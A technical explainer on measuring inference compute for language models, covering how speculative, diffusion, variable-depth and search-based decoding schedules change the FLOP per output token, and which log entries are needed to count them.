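# Measuring and reporting inference compute when the decoding schedule changes the cost of a token

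## How a language model spends compute when it writes text

Inference compute is the arithmetic a computer performs when a trained language model reads a request and writes an answer. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. Engineers measure the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. For years, people could roughly estimate a model's inference compute by multiplying the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer by a constant, because nearly all language models wrote text in the same way, using about the same amount of arithmetic for each token.

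### Tokens, forward passes and active parameters

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 entries and a dataset of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports a vocabulary of 262,000 entries for Gemma 4, a family of models with downloadable weights. A larger vocabulary generally splits the same text into fewer tokens, so a thousand tokens from one model and a thousand from another are not quite the same amount of text.

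A forward pass is one run of the model over its input, which is a sequence of positions that each hold one token. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), sends the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token. Software picks one entry, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This loop, called autoregressive decoding, produces one token per forward pass, with each token conditioned on all the earlier ones.

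The layers consist mostly of large matrices, and the numbers in them are the model's parameters, or weights. A dense model uses all of them for every position. Many current models are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small router picks a few for each position. The active parameters are the weights used for one position.

Gemma 4 26B-A4B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and sends each position through eight of them plus one that is always on. Google DeepMind fine-tuned this model into DiffusionGemma, which can write text in a second way. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists 25.2 billion total parameters for DiffusionGemma, of which 3.85 billion are active.

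The gap between total and active parameters can be much wider. In a June 2026 list of leading open models, Google DeepMind puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Using the total in a compute formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 33. The same list gives no parameter counts for the top closed model, Claude Fable 5. For a model like that, an outsider has to guess the most important input to the formula.

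### Two operations per active parameter

The basic rule is that a forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each position. It follows from how matrix multiplication works, and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives it. To multiply a matrix by a vector, the computer takes each entry of the matrix, multiplies it by one number from the vector, and adds the product to a running total. That makes one multiplication and one addition per entry. Nearly all parameters are entries in such matrices, and each position passes through each active matrix once. The remaining steps, such as rescaling the vectors between layers, are cheap enough to ignore. (Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, because working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.)

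For a model with 3.85 billion active parameters, the rule gives 7.7 billion FLOP per token. A 1,000-token answer takes about 7.7 trillion FLOP, not counting attention or the prompt.

The accuracy of this figure depends partly on which parameters are counted. The last matrix in the model turns the final vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, and in Gemma 4 26B-A4B the vocabulary table has about 740 million parameters. At 2 FLOP each, that is nearly 1.5 billion FLOP per token, or 19% of the total above. Kaplan and colleagues left vocabulary parameters out of their model sizes because their scaling laws were cleaner without them, so a figure that uses their definition omits this compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes it as a separate term and warns that dropping it biases estimates for small models.

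Published parameter counts are also approximate. The component table in the Gemma 4 report lists 2.8 billion active parameters in the layers and 740 million in the vocabulary table. These total 3.54 billion, about 7% less than the 3.8 billion in the report's summary. A discrepancy of that size rarely matters for inference compute, but it means a figure like 7.7 trillion is accurate to two significant digits at most.

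### The attention term

The 2-FLOP rule covers the arithmetic between a position and the weights. The model also does arithmetic between positions, through a mechanism called attention, because the next word depends on the earlier ones. In each layer, the model computes short vectors called queries, keys and values for every position. It compares the current position's query with the key of every earlier position, and the results determine how much of each earlier value to mix in. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

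Comparing one query with one key takes 2 FLOP for each number in the vectors, and mixing in one value takes another 2. Summing over heads, layers and earlier tokens gives the formula that Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, uses for one step of autoregressive decoding:

FLOP per new position ≈ 2P + 4 · L · n_q · d_h · s

Here P is the number of active parameters, L the number of layers, n_q the number of query heads per layer, d_h the length of each head's vectors, and s the number of tokens in the context (the prompt plus the text written so far). Singh leaves out the conversion of scores into proportions, which changes the total by less than 0.6%.

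Kaplan and colleagues use a coefficient of 2 in the attention term where Singh uses 4. The 2 is for an average over a full window of text, in which a typical position has half the window before it, while the 4 is for a single token with s tokens before it. Using the wrong one doubles or halves the attention term.

The attention term is small for short texts. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives a rule of thumb for models of conventional proportions, which is that attention takes more compute than the weight arithmetic only when the context is longer than about eight times the model's width (the length of the vectors that pass between layers). For a width of about 8,000, that is about 64,000 tokens. With Singh's constants for Llama-3-70B, a dense model of roughly that width, the crossover is at about 53,000 tokens.

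Gemma 4 strays further from the rule of thumb. According to *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), the 26B-A4B model has 30 layers, and only every sixth one attends to the whole context. The other 25 look back at most 1,024 tokens, so their attention cost stops growing early. Singh's formula, applied separately to the two kinds of layer, gives these results:

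- Over a 1,000-token answer to a very short prompt, attention adds about 4% to the weight arithmetic.
- For a single new token, it reaches 10% at a context of roughly 2,100 tokens.
- It equals the weight arithmetic near 44,000 tokens, about twice the context that the rule of thumb would suggest for a model of this width.

So an estimate can ignore attention for a short question with a short answer, but not for long documents or long chains of reasoning. Singh describes reasoning workloads as pushing contexts from thousands of tokens toward hundreds of thousands or a million. At 100,000 tokens of context, Gemma 4 26B-A4B uses about three times as much compute per token as it does at the start of a conversation. Multiplying the number of tokens by 2P leaves out that entire increase.

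### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The formula assumes that the model does not redo its work on earlier tokens. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* describes a naive program that redoes all of it, feeding the whole text so far back through the model to get each new token. To write 1,000 tokens this way from an almost empty prompt, the model would compute over 1 position, then 2, then 3, and so on up to 1,000. That is 500,500 positions in all, or about 500 times the weight arithmetic needed to produce the same text.

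The KV cache avoids reprocessing earlier tokens at each step. In autoregressive decoding, a token attends only to earlier tokens, so its keys and values never change once the model has computed them. The program stores them, and each later pass processes only the new position and looks up the rest. The attention term remains because, in layers that attend to the whole context, the model still has to compare each new query with every stored key.

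The key-value cache takes up memory. For Llama-3-70B, Singh calculates about 330 kilobytes per token, or 42 gigabytes for a context of 128,000 tokens. Gemma 4 26B-A4B needs far less, 0.28 gigabytes at 32,000 tokens, because it uses short-range layers and lower-precision storage.

With a cache, inference has two phases. In the first, often called prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so one forward pass can process them together and fill the cache. In the second phase, generation, the model writes the answer one position at a time, since each token depends on those before it. Each position takes the same 2P operations in either phase, but reading a long prompt keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy, while generating text for a few users at a time leaves them mostly waiting for data from memory.

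Many estimates leave out the compute used to process the prompt, which for some uses is most of the total. The table applies the same formula to a 1,000-token answer from Gemma 4 26B-A4B, first with a prompt too short to matter and then with one of 10,000 tokens.

| Trillion FLOP | Very short prompt | 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | about 0 | 89 |
| Writing the answer, weights | 7.7 | 7.7 |
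| Writing the answer, attention | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Total | 8.0 | 99 |

The 89 trillion figure is somewhat high because only the last position of the prompt needs vocabulary scores, and a program that skips the others saves around 15 trillion. Even so, the long prompt raises the total roughly tenfold without changing the length of the answer.

A server may also have part of the prompt in its cache, for instance when many requests open with the same instructions. Singh gives the example of a 128,000-token prompt for Llama-3-70B. Processing the whole prompt takes 3.94 × 10^16 FLOP. If the first 96,000 tokens are cached from an earlier request, processing the rest takes 1.39 × 10^16 FLOP, or 2.8 times less. Someone who sees only the prompt and the answer cannot tell whether the cache was used.

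### Why counting tokens worked, and when it stops working

Autoregressive decoding with a KV cache is the baseline for most comparisons. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, measured newer methods against a Llama model that wrote one token per step with a cache. Each output token in this baseline takes one forward pass over one new position, so the numbers of output tokens, forward passes and positions processed during generation are equal, give or take one. A fair estimate of the compute is therefore 2P times the number of output tokens, where P is the number of active parameters, plus the compute for the prompt and, if the context is long, an attention term.

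The compute a model spends on each token depends partly on its decoding schedule, the rule that sets how many forward passes to run, over which positions, and when tokens become final. Speculative decoding guesses several tokens with little compute and checks them together, so the main model computes over some positions whose tokens never appear in the output. Diffusion decoding fills a block of positions in parallel and refines it over several passes. Variable-depth models also vary the compute per token, by running more layers at some positions than at others.

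DiffusionGemma can generate text autoregressively or by diffusion with the same weights, so neither the number of tokens nor the number of passes is enough to determine how much arithmetic it does. In autoregressive mode, 1,000 tokens take about 1,000 forward passes, each covering one position. In diffusion mode, the model works on blocks of 256 positions and averaged around 20 output tokens per forward pass in Google DeepMind's tests. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about 50 passes, each covering 256 positions.

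Researchers need a reliable measure of inference compute to tell whether a new decoding method reduces the total work or only shifts it to another step. Peng and colleagues found that studies of diffusion models report efficiency inconsistently, some as delay per token and others as tokens per second on particular hardware. Evaluators need the measure to report how much compute a model used to get a test score, and regulators need it where the law sets a threshold in operations. Buyers need it because the price per token is a poor guide to the compute used to produce each one.

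## Working out how the decoding schedule changes the cost of a token

A decoding schedule can differ from the autoregressive baseline in the number of forward passes, the number of positions in each pass, the layers each position goes through, or the number of continuations the model processes at once. To estimate the compute used for an answer, an analyst has to know which of these quantities the schedule changes, whether the operator sets them in advance or they depend on the text, and whether the serving software records them.

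The most useful number to track is positions processed, which is the total number of token positions the model computes over in all forward passes, including positions that yield no output. With speculative or diffusion decoding, it can be many times the total number of input and output tokens.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding pairs the main model, called the target model, with a drafter, which guesses upcoming tokens and uses less compute. The target model can process all the guesses in one pass, as it does the tokens of a prompt, including any that turn out to be wrong.

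*Exstill* (2026), which describes a chip for running drafters, lays out one round. The drafter proposes K tokens, and the target model runs a single pass over them, which gives its own prediction at each drafted position. The software compares the two from left to right and keeps the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch, where it inserts the target model's token and discards the rest of the draft. If all K tokens match, the target model supplies the next one. Each pass therefore yields the accepted tokens plus one, for a total of 1 to K + 1.

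*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard definition of a "match" when the model samples tokens at random. If the drafter gave a token probability d and the target model gives it p, the software accepts it with probability min(1, p/d). For example, it accepts a token four times out of five if the drafter gave it 50% and the target gives it 40%. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the part of the target's distribution that exceeds the drafter's. The output then follows exactly the target model's own distribution, so a poor drafter wastes compute but does not change the quality of the text.

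*ReAnchor* (2026) uses another acceptance rule, which samples a token from the target model at each position and keeps the draft until the two differ. This rule is also exact, and it needs no drafter probabilities. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) trains models that draft and check their own blocks, and loosens the check to accept any token to which the model gives a high enough probability. On average, this raised the number of accepted tokens per call by 46.5% at comparable quality, which would cut the number of passes by about a third. Any description of the schedule should therefore include the acceptance rule as well as the draft length.

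How much a pass yields depends on luck. *The economics of speculative decoding*, a 2026 essay, models it with a fixed chance α that each drafted token passes and a draft length γ:

expected tokens per pass = 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

The 1 is the target model's own token, which is always produced. The first drafted token counts with probability α, the second counts only if both are accepted, and so on. The target model processes γ + 1 positions each time, however many drafted tokens are accepted. The table shows the results for two acceptance rates.

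| Draft length | Positions per pass | Tokens per pass at 80% | Positions per token at 80% | Tokens per pass at 60% | Positions per token at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 9 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 16 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 6.4 |

Longer drafts soon do little to reduce the number of passes, but they keep adding positions. At 60% acceptance, going from 4 drafted tokens to 15 nearly triples the positions processed per output token and reduces the number of passes by only about 8%.

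The essay treats a constant α as the optimistic case, because in practice acceptance falls toward the end of a draft and depends on the text. *ReAnchor* plots the accepted length for each round on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The lengths vary widely, with a spike at 16, the most its draft block allows. An average combines the rounds that reached this maximum with those where a token was rejected early.

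*Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) tested five drafting methods on 11 current models. Every drafter had fewer tokens accepted on conversation than on code, and every trained drafter did worse on Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, than on English. An operator's average acceptance therefore changes with the traffic, even if the settings stay the same.

The drafters also differ in how they work:

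- An n-gram drafter looks for an earlier place in the context that resembles the latest words and copies what came next. It runs no neural network.
- A draft head consists of one or a few extra layers that read the main model's internal state. Multi-token prediction heads belong here. A head drafts one token at a time, so a draft of five takes five small passes in sequence.
- A block drafter is a separate small network that drafts a whole block in one pass.

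Gemma 4 26B-A4B verifies 4 positions per request in each pass with the n-gram drafter, 6 with Google's draft head, and 16 with the block drafter DFlash. These figures include the last accepted token, which goes through the pass again with the draft.

The serving engine in these tests, SGLang, verifies the full number of positions for every request at every step, regardless of the drafter's confidence, so the width of a pass is constant and only the number of passes varies. One of the drafters, DSpark, offers a mode that verifies fewer tokens for some requests, which would make both vary. But on the H100 GPU, the mode's cost table listed so little overhead for an extra position that it verified all of them anyway. The processor still does the arithmetic for a rejected position, though this may add little time when it is mostly waiting for memory.

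Readers who know only that a system uses speculative decoding can estimate its compute per token only very roughly. Google DeepMind says state-of-the-art methods produce 3 to 6 tokens per forward pass with drafts of eight tokens, but it measured only 1.4 for Gemma 4 26B-A4B with multi-token prediction.

### Diffusion decoding

In masked diffusion, the most common form of diffusion decoding, every position starts as a placeholder. *Accelerating Masked Diffusion Large Language Models* (Gwak, Lee and colleagues, 2026) breaks each denoising step into three parts. The model predicts a token for every position, then the software selects which positions to fill and commits tokens there. The next step repeats this with the new tokens in place.

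The survey distinguishes the length of the generated text from the length the model processes in each pass. The processed length typically includes the prompt and the whole span being generated, even if a step changes only a few tokens. This is the main reason the number of passes is such a poor measure of compute in diffusion decoding.

*CD4LM* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several schedules on LLaDA-8B, an open masked diffusion model. All of them allocate a full canvas of 256 positions before the length of the answer is known. In pure diffusion, the model can fill any position at any step. In block diffusion, it works from left to right in blocks of 32 positions and finishes each block before starting the next. With a block size of 1, it fills positions one at a time from left to right.

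The number of passes is predictable when the model commits a fixed number of tokens per step. Filling 256 positions takes 256 passes at one token per step, 128 at two, 64 at four and 32 at eight, whatever the question, though accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems collapsed at four tokens per step. With a confidence threshold, the number of passes depends on the text. Liang and colleagues commit every position in the active block whose top prediction has a probability of at least 0.95, with a minimum and a maximum number per step. On the same arithmetic problems, a retrained version of the model averaged 76.3 passes. Their main experiments recompute the whole sequence at each pass, so 76 passes process about 19,500 positions, not counting the prompt, to produce at most 256 tokens of text.

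Caching can reduce the number of positions computed in each pass, but it is harder in these models than in autoregressive ones. Each position attends to later positions as well as earlier ones, so filling in one token changes the keys and values of all the others. *dInfer* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025) accepts some stale keys and values. While the model works on a block, the software recomputes them only for the masked positions and their close neighbours, and reuses the old ones elsewhere. It refreshes the entire cache when the block is complete. Passes in the same answer therefore compute different numbers of positions, and the total compute depends as much on the refresh policy as on the number of steps.

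The compute used per token also depends on whether the software keeps refining positions after the answer has ended. *dInfer* allots 1,024 positions to each answer, in blocks of 64. Once an end-of-text marker appears in a block, the software fills the remaining blocks without running the model, which improved efficiency by 15 to 40%.

### DiffusionGemma's sampler, step by step

DiffusionGemma combines block diffusion with an exact cache by running the same weights in two modes. The first mode reads the prompt and the finished blocks and stores their keys and values. In this mode, each position attends only to earlier positions, as in an ordinary language model. In the second mode, all 256 positions of the current block attend to one another and to the stored context. The current block never alters the keys and values of earlier text, so the cache stays valid.

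It also differs from masked diffusion by starting from a block of random vocabulary entries. During refinement, any token can change into any other until the whole block is final, so the model can revise choices it made in earlier steps.

With the settings that Google DeepMind recommends, the sampler handles each block as follows:

1. It fills the 256 positions with random tokens.
2. It runs a forward pass over the block, which gives a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position, and notes the most likely token at each.
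3. It computes the entropy of each position's prediction. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when one token has all the probability.
4. From the second pass on, it checks whether to stop. It stops if the mean entropy over the block is at most 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous pass. Those tokens become the text.
5. Otherwise it draws a token at every position, ranks the positions from most to least certain, and accepts tokens down the ranking until it has used up an entropy budget of 0.1.
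6. It overwrites all other positions with new random tokens and returns to the second step, for at most 48 passes.

The model also feeds its previous predictions into the next pass through a small extra network. This requires multiplying the predicted probabilities by the vocabulary table, which adds arithmetic that a plain parameter count doesn't include.

The budget in the fifth step lets the sampler accept another token as long as the entropies of those already accepted total no more than 0.1. Suppose the four most certain positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.20. The first three total 0.09, so the sampler also accepts the fourth, despite its high entropy, but not the fifth. It accepts at least one token at every step.

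The stopping threshold is a mean entropy of 0.005 per position, which allows a total of 1.28 over 256 positions. That total is well above the budget, so a block can stop while the sampler would still be rerolling some of its positions. The threshold is still strict. If the entropies are in natural-log units, a position reaches 0.005 when its top token has about 99.94% of the probability and one other token has the rest.

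The 48-step limit affects even blocks that never reach it. The sampler sharpens the probabilities by dividing the model's scores by a temperature, which falls from 0.8 toward 0.4 over the 48 possible steps. A block that stops at step 12 ends at a temperature of about 0.71. With a lower limit, the temperature would fall faster, which would change how soon the predictions become confident. The limit therefore belongs in the record along with the thresholds.

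After finishing a block, the model runs one more pass over it in the first mode to store its keys and values. The last block doesn't need this pass because nothing follows it. An answer of K blocks therefore takes all its denoising steps plus K − 1 storage passes.

For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the model fills four blocks, or 1,024 positions, and discards anything after the end-of-text marker. At 12 steps per block, Google DeepMind's approximate average, it runs 48 denoising steps and 3 storage passes. These 51 passes process about 13,000 positions, or 13 for each token delivered. The rules allow from 11 passes, if every block stops at the second step, to 195, if every block runs to the limit.

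Measured averages fall well inside that range but differ by task. Google DeepMind weights the steps by the number of tokens in each block when calculating the average. Without a reasoning phase, the model averaged 7.5 steps on grade-school arithmetic and 18.5 on competitive programming problems from Codeforces. On Sudoku, the original model averaged 40.65 steps and solved none of the puzzles. After fine-tuning, it averaged 10.72 steps and solved 84% of them.

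A low step count does not always mean that the task was easy. With a limit of 48 steps, an early version of DiffusionGemma often got stuck repeating the same few tokens. Repetition is easy to predict, so the entropy collapsed and the sampler stopped early, which gave a low step count even though the answers were bad.

The model computes over all 256 positions in a block even if the answer fills only a few of them, so short answers yield fewer output tokens per forward pass. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model took a similar number of steps per block without reasoning (14.4) and with it (13.0). But tokens per forward (TPF), the output tokens divided by the forward passes, was 9.0 without reasoning and 17.2 with it, probably because answers without reasoning averaged 239 tokens and many left much of their only block empty.

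TPF has more than one definition. Google DeepMind divides the number of tokens by the denoising steps plus the storage passes. Ma, Du and colleagues divide it by the diffusion iterations, excluding cache updates, and average the result over answers. For the 1,000-token example, the first definition gives 19.6 and the second 20.8. Neither definition counts the pass that processes the prompt.

### Models that vary their depth

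In all the schedules so far, every position goes through every layer, so each position takes about the same amount of compute. In variable-depth models, the number of layers can differ between positions, so a compute estimate based on a log can be wrong even if the log records every pass and every position correctly.

Early exit is the simplest schedule that varies the compute per token. After certain layers, the software uses the model's intermediate state to predict the next token and skips the remaining layers if the prediction is certain enough. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) tests certainty with an entropy threshold and counts the skipped layers as compute saved. Each test requires multiplying by the vocabulary table, so a full count has to subtract the tests' compute from the savings.

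Layer skipping is more selective. *Dr.LLM* (2025) adds a small router to each layer of an existing model, which decides whether to skip the layer, run it once or repeat it. It measures compute as the number of layers run, summed over all forward passes, which is a good unit for any system of this type. *Think-at-Hard* (2025) contrasts learned routers with SkipDecode, an older method that runs fewer and fewer layers as the answer gets longer. An analyst can work out how many layers a fixed rule like SkipDecode's runs for a token from the token's position in the text, but needs a log of the router's decisions to get the same number for a learned router.

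Serving software can also change how much compute a token uses. *vSkipper* (2026), a system for layer skipping in a production engine, has a "dense" mode, which runs every layer, and a "routed" mode, which lets tokens skip some. For each request, it sets the mode separately for reading the prompt and writing the answer, and uses routing only when the saving outweighs the overhead. Two identical requests to the same model may therefore use different amounts of compute because the server was busier for one of them. A skipped layer still takes some compute, because the engine applies a small projection to the token and keeps the KV cache complete.

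Looped models run the same block of layers several times. A block that runs four times does as much arithmetic as a block four times as deep, but stores only one set of weights. The formula of 2 FLOP per active parameter still works, but only if it counts each weight once for every time the model uses it.

Some looped models have a fixed depth, such as Nanbeige-4.2-3B, which always runs two loops. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) reports that its performance fell to zero when run with one. The Ouro models run up to four loops and have an exit gate, a small component that estimates after each loop the probability that the token should stop there. The software adds up these probabilities and takes the token's prediction from the first loop at which the total reaches a threshold.

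In Ouro's released code, however, an early exit saves no compute. A later token that runs a fourth loop needs the keys and values that every earlier token produced in its own fourth loop, so the code runs all four loops for every token and reads some predictions from an earlier loop. Mishra and colleagues made the model stop computing at the exit by letting later tokens use the deepest keys and values that the exited token produced. With this change, Ouro-1.4B averaged 2.39 loops per generated token at an exit threshold of 0.3 and 3.05 at 0.5. A 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version averaged between 2.24 and 2.83.

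These exit depths vary less from token to token than the design suggests. Almost no tokens exited after the first loop, and at the lower threshold about 80% of the reasoning models' generated tokens exited after the second. Most tokens also exited at the same depth as the token before them. At least for Ouro, compute depends more on the threshold than on the difficulty of individual tokens.

Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, show that "average depth" can refer to three different numbers: the depth that the gate predicts, the depth at which the exit rule stops the average token, and the depth that a batch of requests actually runs. They trained their own looped models with a limit of eight loops. The table gives the results for two models of 370 million parameters whose gates they trained differently.

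| Training method | Loops the gate predicts | Loops before the average token stops | Loops a batch of 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score a blend of all loops | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Score every loop separately | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The gap between the first two columns comes from the exit rule. Suppose the gate puts 18% of its probability on the eighth loop and most of the rest on early ones. The average may be 3.7 loops, but a rule that waits until the cumulative probability reaches 90% has to run all eight. The last column is higher because tokens in a batch move through the loops together, and the pass continues until the last token meets the exit rule. Tokens that met it earlier keep running, although their predictions no longer change.

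Batching can eliminate nearly all the compute saved by skipping loops. When Wu and colleagues tested Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter model at a threshold that preserved its quality, individual tokens skipped about a tenth of the loops, while a pass over 32 tokens skipped about 1%. Mishra and colleagues report reductions of up to 30% in average depth for the same family. These estimates do not contradict each other, because the two groups judged quality differently, one by how well the model predicts a given text and the other mostly by its answers on benchmarks. But the 30% is an average over tokens, and an operator gets it only if tokens that finish early don't have to wait for the rest of the batch.

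When a token stops early, a scheduler can give its place in the batch to a token from another request, because every loop uses the same weights. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) presents a scheduler that does this and tests exit rules for it on Ouro and on Huginn, a looped model that stops when its predictions settle. The scheduler needs a prediction one loop ahead that a token will exit, so an additional gate is trained to provide it. With this kind of scheduler, the average number of loops per token is close to the compute actually used, whereas with an ordinary scheduler the compute depends on the maximum number of loops in each batch.

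### Search inside a decoding step

Some decoders evaluate several candidate continuations before choosing one. The GPU can process all of them in one batched pass, which raises the step count by one, the same as for a single candidate.

*Planner-Guided Recursive Exploration for Diffusion Language Model Decoding* (Cui, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method for masked diffusion. At each step, a small planner network predicts from the unfinished text whether a search would help. If so, the software picks four uncertain positions and makes four copies of the text, each with a different one of those positions filled in. The model runs on all four copies together, and the software scores each copy based on how many other positions the model can now fill with confidence. If the scores are too close to separate the copies, the search extends further ahead, up to three steps in all.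 The software then keeps the best copy.

The researchers plot accuracy against decoding steps, which they define as the average number of forward passes. A pass over four copies covers four times as many positions as a pass over one, but the plot doesn't show this difference. The step count may also leave out some passes. The researchers also attribute the longer time per step to extra batched passes during the search, which would make each step slower only if they weren't counted as steps themselves.

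The reported overhead is small, about 4% more time per step, but it is relative to ETE, an earlier method that already searches one step ahead. The 4% therefore covers only the extra time for looking further ahead and leaves out the time ETE already spends searching. It also measures time rather than computation, and a processor with idle arithmetic units can compute over four copies in little more time than it needs for one.

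How much computation the step count omits depends on how often a system searches. LookUM, another method in the same comparison, searches at every step, so its settings are enough to calculate the extra positions. ETE searches only when the model's confidence is low, and the planner determines case by case whether to search. For these two, the software has to record each search as it happens. Gwak and colleagues propose counting all model evaluations, including the extra ones within a step. This count includes passes that run one after another, but branches that share a batched pass can still be counted as one evaluation unless the log also gives the number of branches.

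Speculative decoding can hide branches in the same way. The n-gram drafter in SGLang can submit a tree of alternative continuations for checking. The models that Draxler and colleagues trained draft the next block in the same pass that checks the current one. The number of tokens that will be accepted isn't known yet, so the model drafts a proposal for each possible outcome and keeps one. With eight-token blocks, one pass drafts eight proposals of eight tokens, or 64 positions. Under exact acceptance, these models averaged about 2 tokens per call. A log of only tokens and calls would make them look about twice as efficient as the autoregressive baseline, although each call covers many more positions.

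### What varies, and where to find it

The table shows what each family of schedules changes and which log entries are needed to reconstruct the compute. If a system combines schedules from several rows, for instance by adding a drafter to a model that skips layers, its log must include the entries for each row.

| Family | Forward passes | Positions per pass | Depth per position | Branches | Log entries that reveal it |
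|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive with cache | One per token | One | Fixed | One | Prompt tokens, cached prompt tokens, output tokens |
| Speculative | Vary with acceptance | Draft length plus one, usually fixed | Fixed | One, or a tree | Verification passes, positions verified in each, drafter type and drafter passes |
| Full-sequence diffusion, fixed steps | Fixed by the settings | Prompt plus canvas, unless cached | Fixed | One | Canvas length, tokens per step, cache policy |
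| Full-sequence diffusion, confidence threshold | Vary with the text | Prompt plus canvas, unless cached | Fixed | One | Passes for each answer, canvas length, cache policy |
| Block diffusion with adaptive stopping | Vary by block | Block length, sometimes more when the cache refreshes | Fixed | One | Steps for each block, number of blocks, storage or refresh passes |
| Early exit and layer skipping | As in the underlying schedule | As in the underlying schedule | Varies by token | One | Layers run for each token, dense or routed mode |
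| Looped | As in the underlying schedule | As in the underlying schedule | Fixed, or varies by token and batch | One | Loops run in each batched pass, batch size, exit threshold |
| Batched search | Vary with search depth | Multiplied by the number of branches | Fixed | Several, at some or all steps | Branches in each pass, search passes, how often the search ran |

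## Counting the operations in one generation

An analyst with a complete log of the forward passes can calculate the number of operations needed to generate an answer without access to the hardware. This analytical count is the amount of arithmetic that the model's design requires for the passes that ran. It doesn't measure how long the passes took or how much energy they used.

### The procedure

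1. List every forward pass that ran because of the request, and note which model ran it.
2. For each pass, record how many positions the model computed, across all branches. Leave out positions whose keys and values came from a cache.
3. If the depth varies, record how many layers each position went through.
4. Multiply the positions by 2 FLOP per active parameter.
5. Add attention, any helper model (with its own parameter count) and any large calculation in the sampler.
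6. Divide the total by the number of output tokens.

For a single pass, steps 2 to 5 come to:

FLOP per pass ≈ 2 · n · (r · P_layers + P_vocab) + 4 · L · n_q · d_h · n · s

Here n is the number of positions computed, and s is the average number of positions that each attends to. P_layers is the number of active parameters in the layers, and P_vocab is the number in the vocabulary table. The factor r adjusts for depth. It is 1 for an ordinary model, 0.5 for a position that skips half the layers, and 3 for a looped model that runs its whole stack three times. L is the number of layers that ran. As before, n_q is the number of query heads and d_h is the length of each.

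The vocabulary table has its own term because some passes don't need it. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper about a model that answers questions on heart recordings, shows this in its formulas for autoregressive decoding. For a prompt of T tokens and an answer of n tokens, they are:

Reading: 2 · p · T + 4 · L · d · T² + 2 · d · V

Writing: 2 · p · n + 4 · L · d · (nT + n(n − 1)/2) + 2 · d · V · n

Here p is the number of parameters in the layers, d is the model's width and V is the size of the vocabulary. The vocabulary term appears n times for the answer but only once for the prompt, because only the last prompt position has to predict a token. The expression in brackets sums the context lengths for the new tokens, since the first attends to T earlier positions, the second to T + 1, and so on.

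The first formula counts T² pairs of positions, but an ordinary language model needs about half of them because each position attends only to earlier ones. Whether the processor computes the other half anyway depends on the software. The full T² is correct for a diffusion block, in which every position attends to every other.

*LEAP-LLM* counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and this report does the same. Some profiling tools count the pair as one "multiply-accumulate", so their numbers are half as large. The paper leaves out the encoders that turn a heart recording into input for the language model, because its aim was to isolate the language model's compute. A count of the total compute for a request has to include such components. DiffusionGemma's 3.85 billion active parameters, for instance, exclude a 550-million-parameter vision encoder that processes images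 in the prompt.

In a mixture-of-experts model, it is a mistake to count operations from the number of different experts used in a pass. Google DeepMind reports that one DiffusionGemma pass over 256 positions uses about 84 different experts per layer on average, compared with eight for a single token. The higher number determines how many weights the processor has to read, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, because each position still goes through only eight experts and the shared one.

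### From denoising steps to positions processed

Papers on diffusion decoding usually report the number of denoising steps, which is two conversions away from an operation count. The first is from steps to model evaluations. In their survey of masked diffusion, Gwak and colleagues write the total as a sum over the steps:

N_fwd = G_1 + G_2 + … + G_T

T is the number of steps, and G_t is the number of forward passes in step t. G_t is at least one, and it is higher if the decoder uses guidance (extra passes that steer the output), checks drafts, or explores several candidates. Two decoders with the same T can therefore differ severalfold in N_fwd, the total number of forward passes.

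The second conversion is from evaluations to positions. The survey's formula is part of a latency breakdown in which the time for one pass depends on the processed length, usually the prompt plus the span being generated. Gwak and colleagues advise researchers to define this length and to report T and G_t together. An operation count also requires the processed length. Suppose a decoder without a cache runs 64 steps with two passes each, over a 128-token prompt and a 256-position canvas. It evaluates 384 positions 128 times, or 49,152 positions in total. Someone who knew only the number of steps and the canvas length would calculate 16,384, a third of the true figure.

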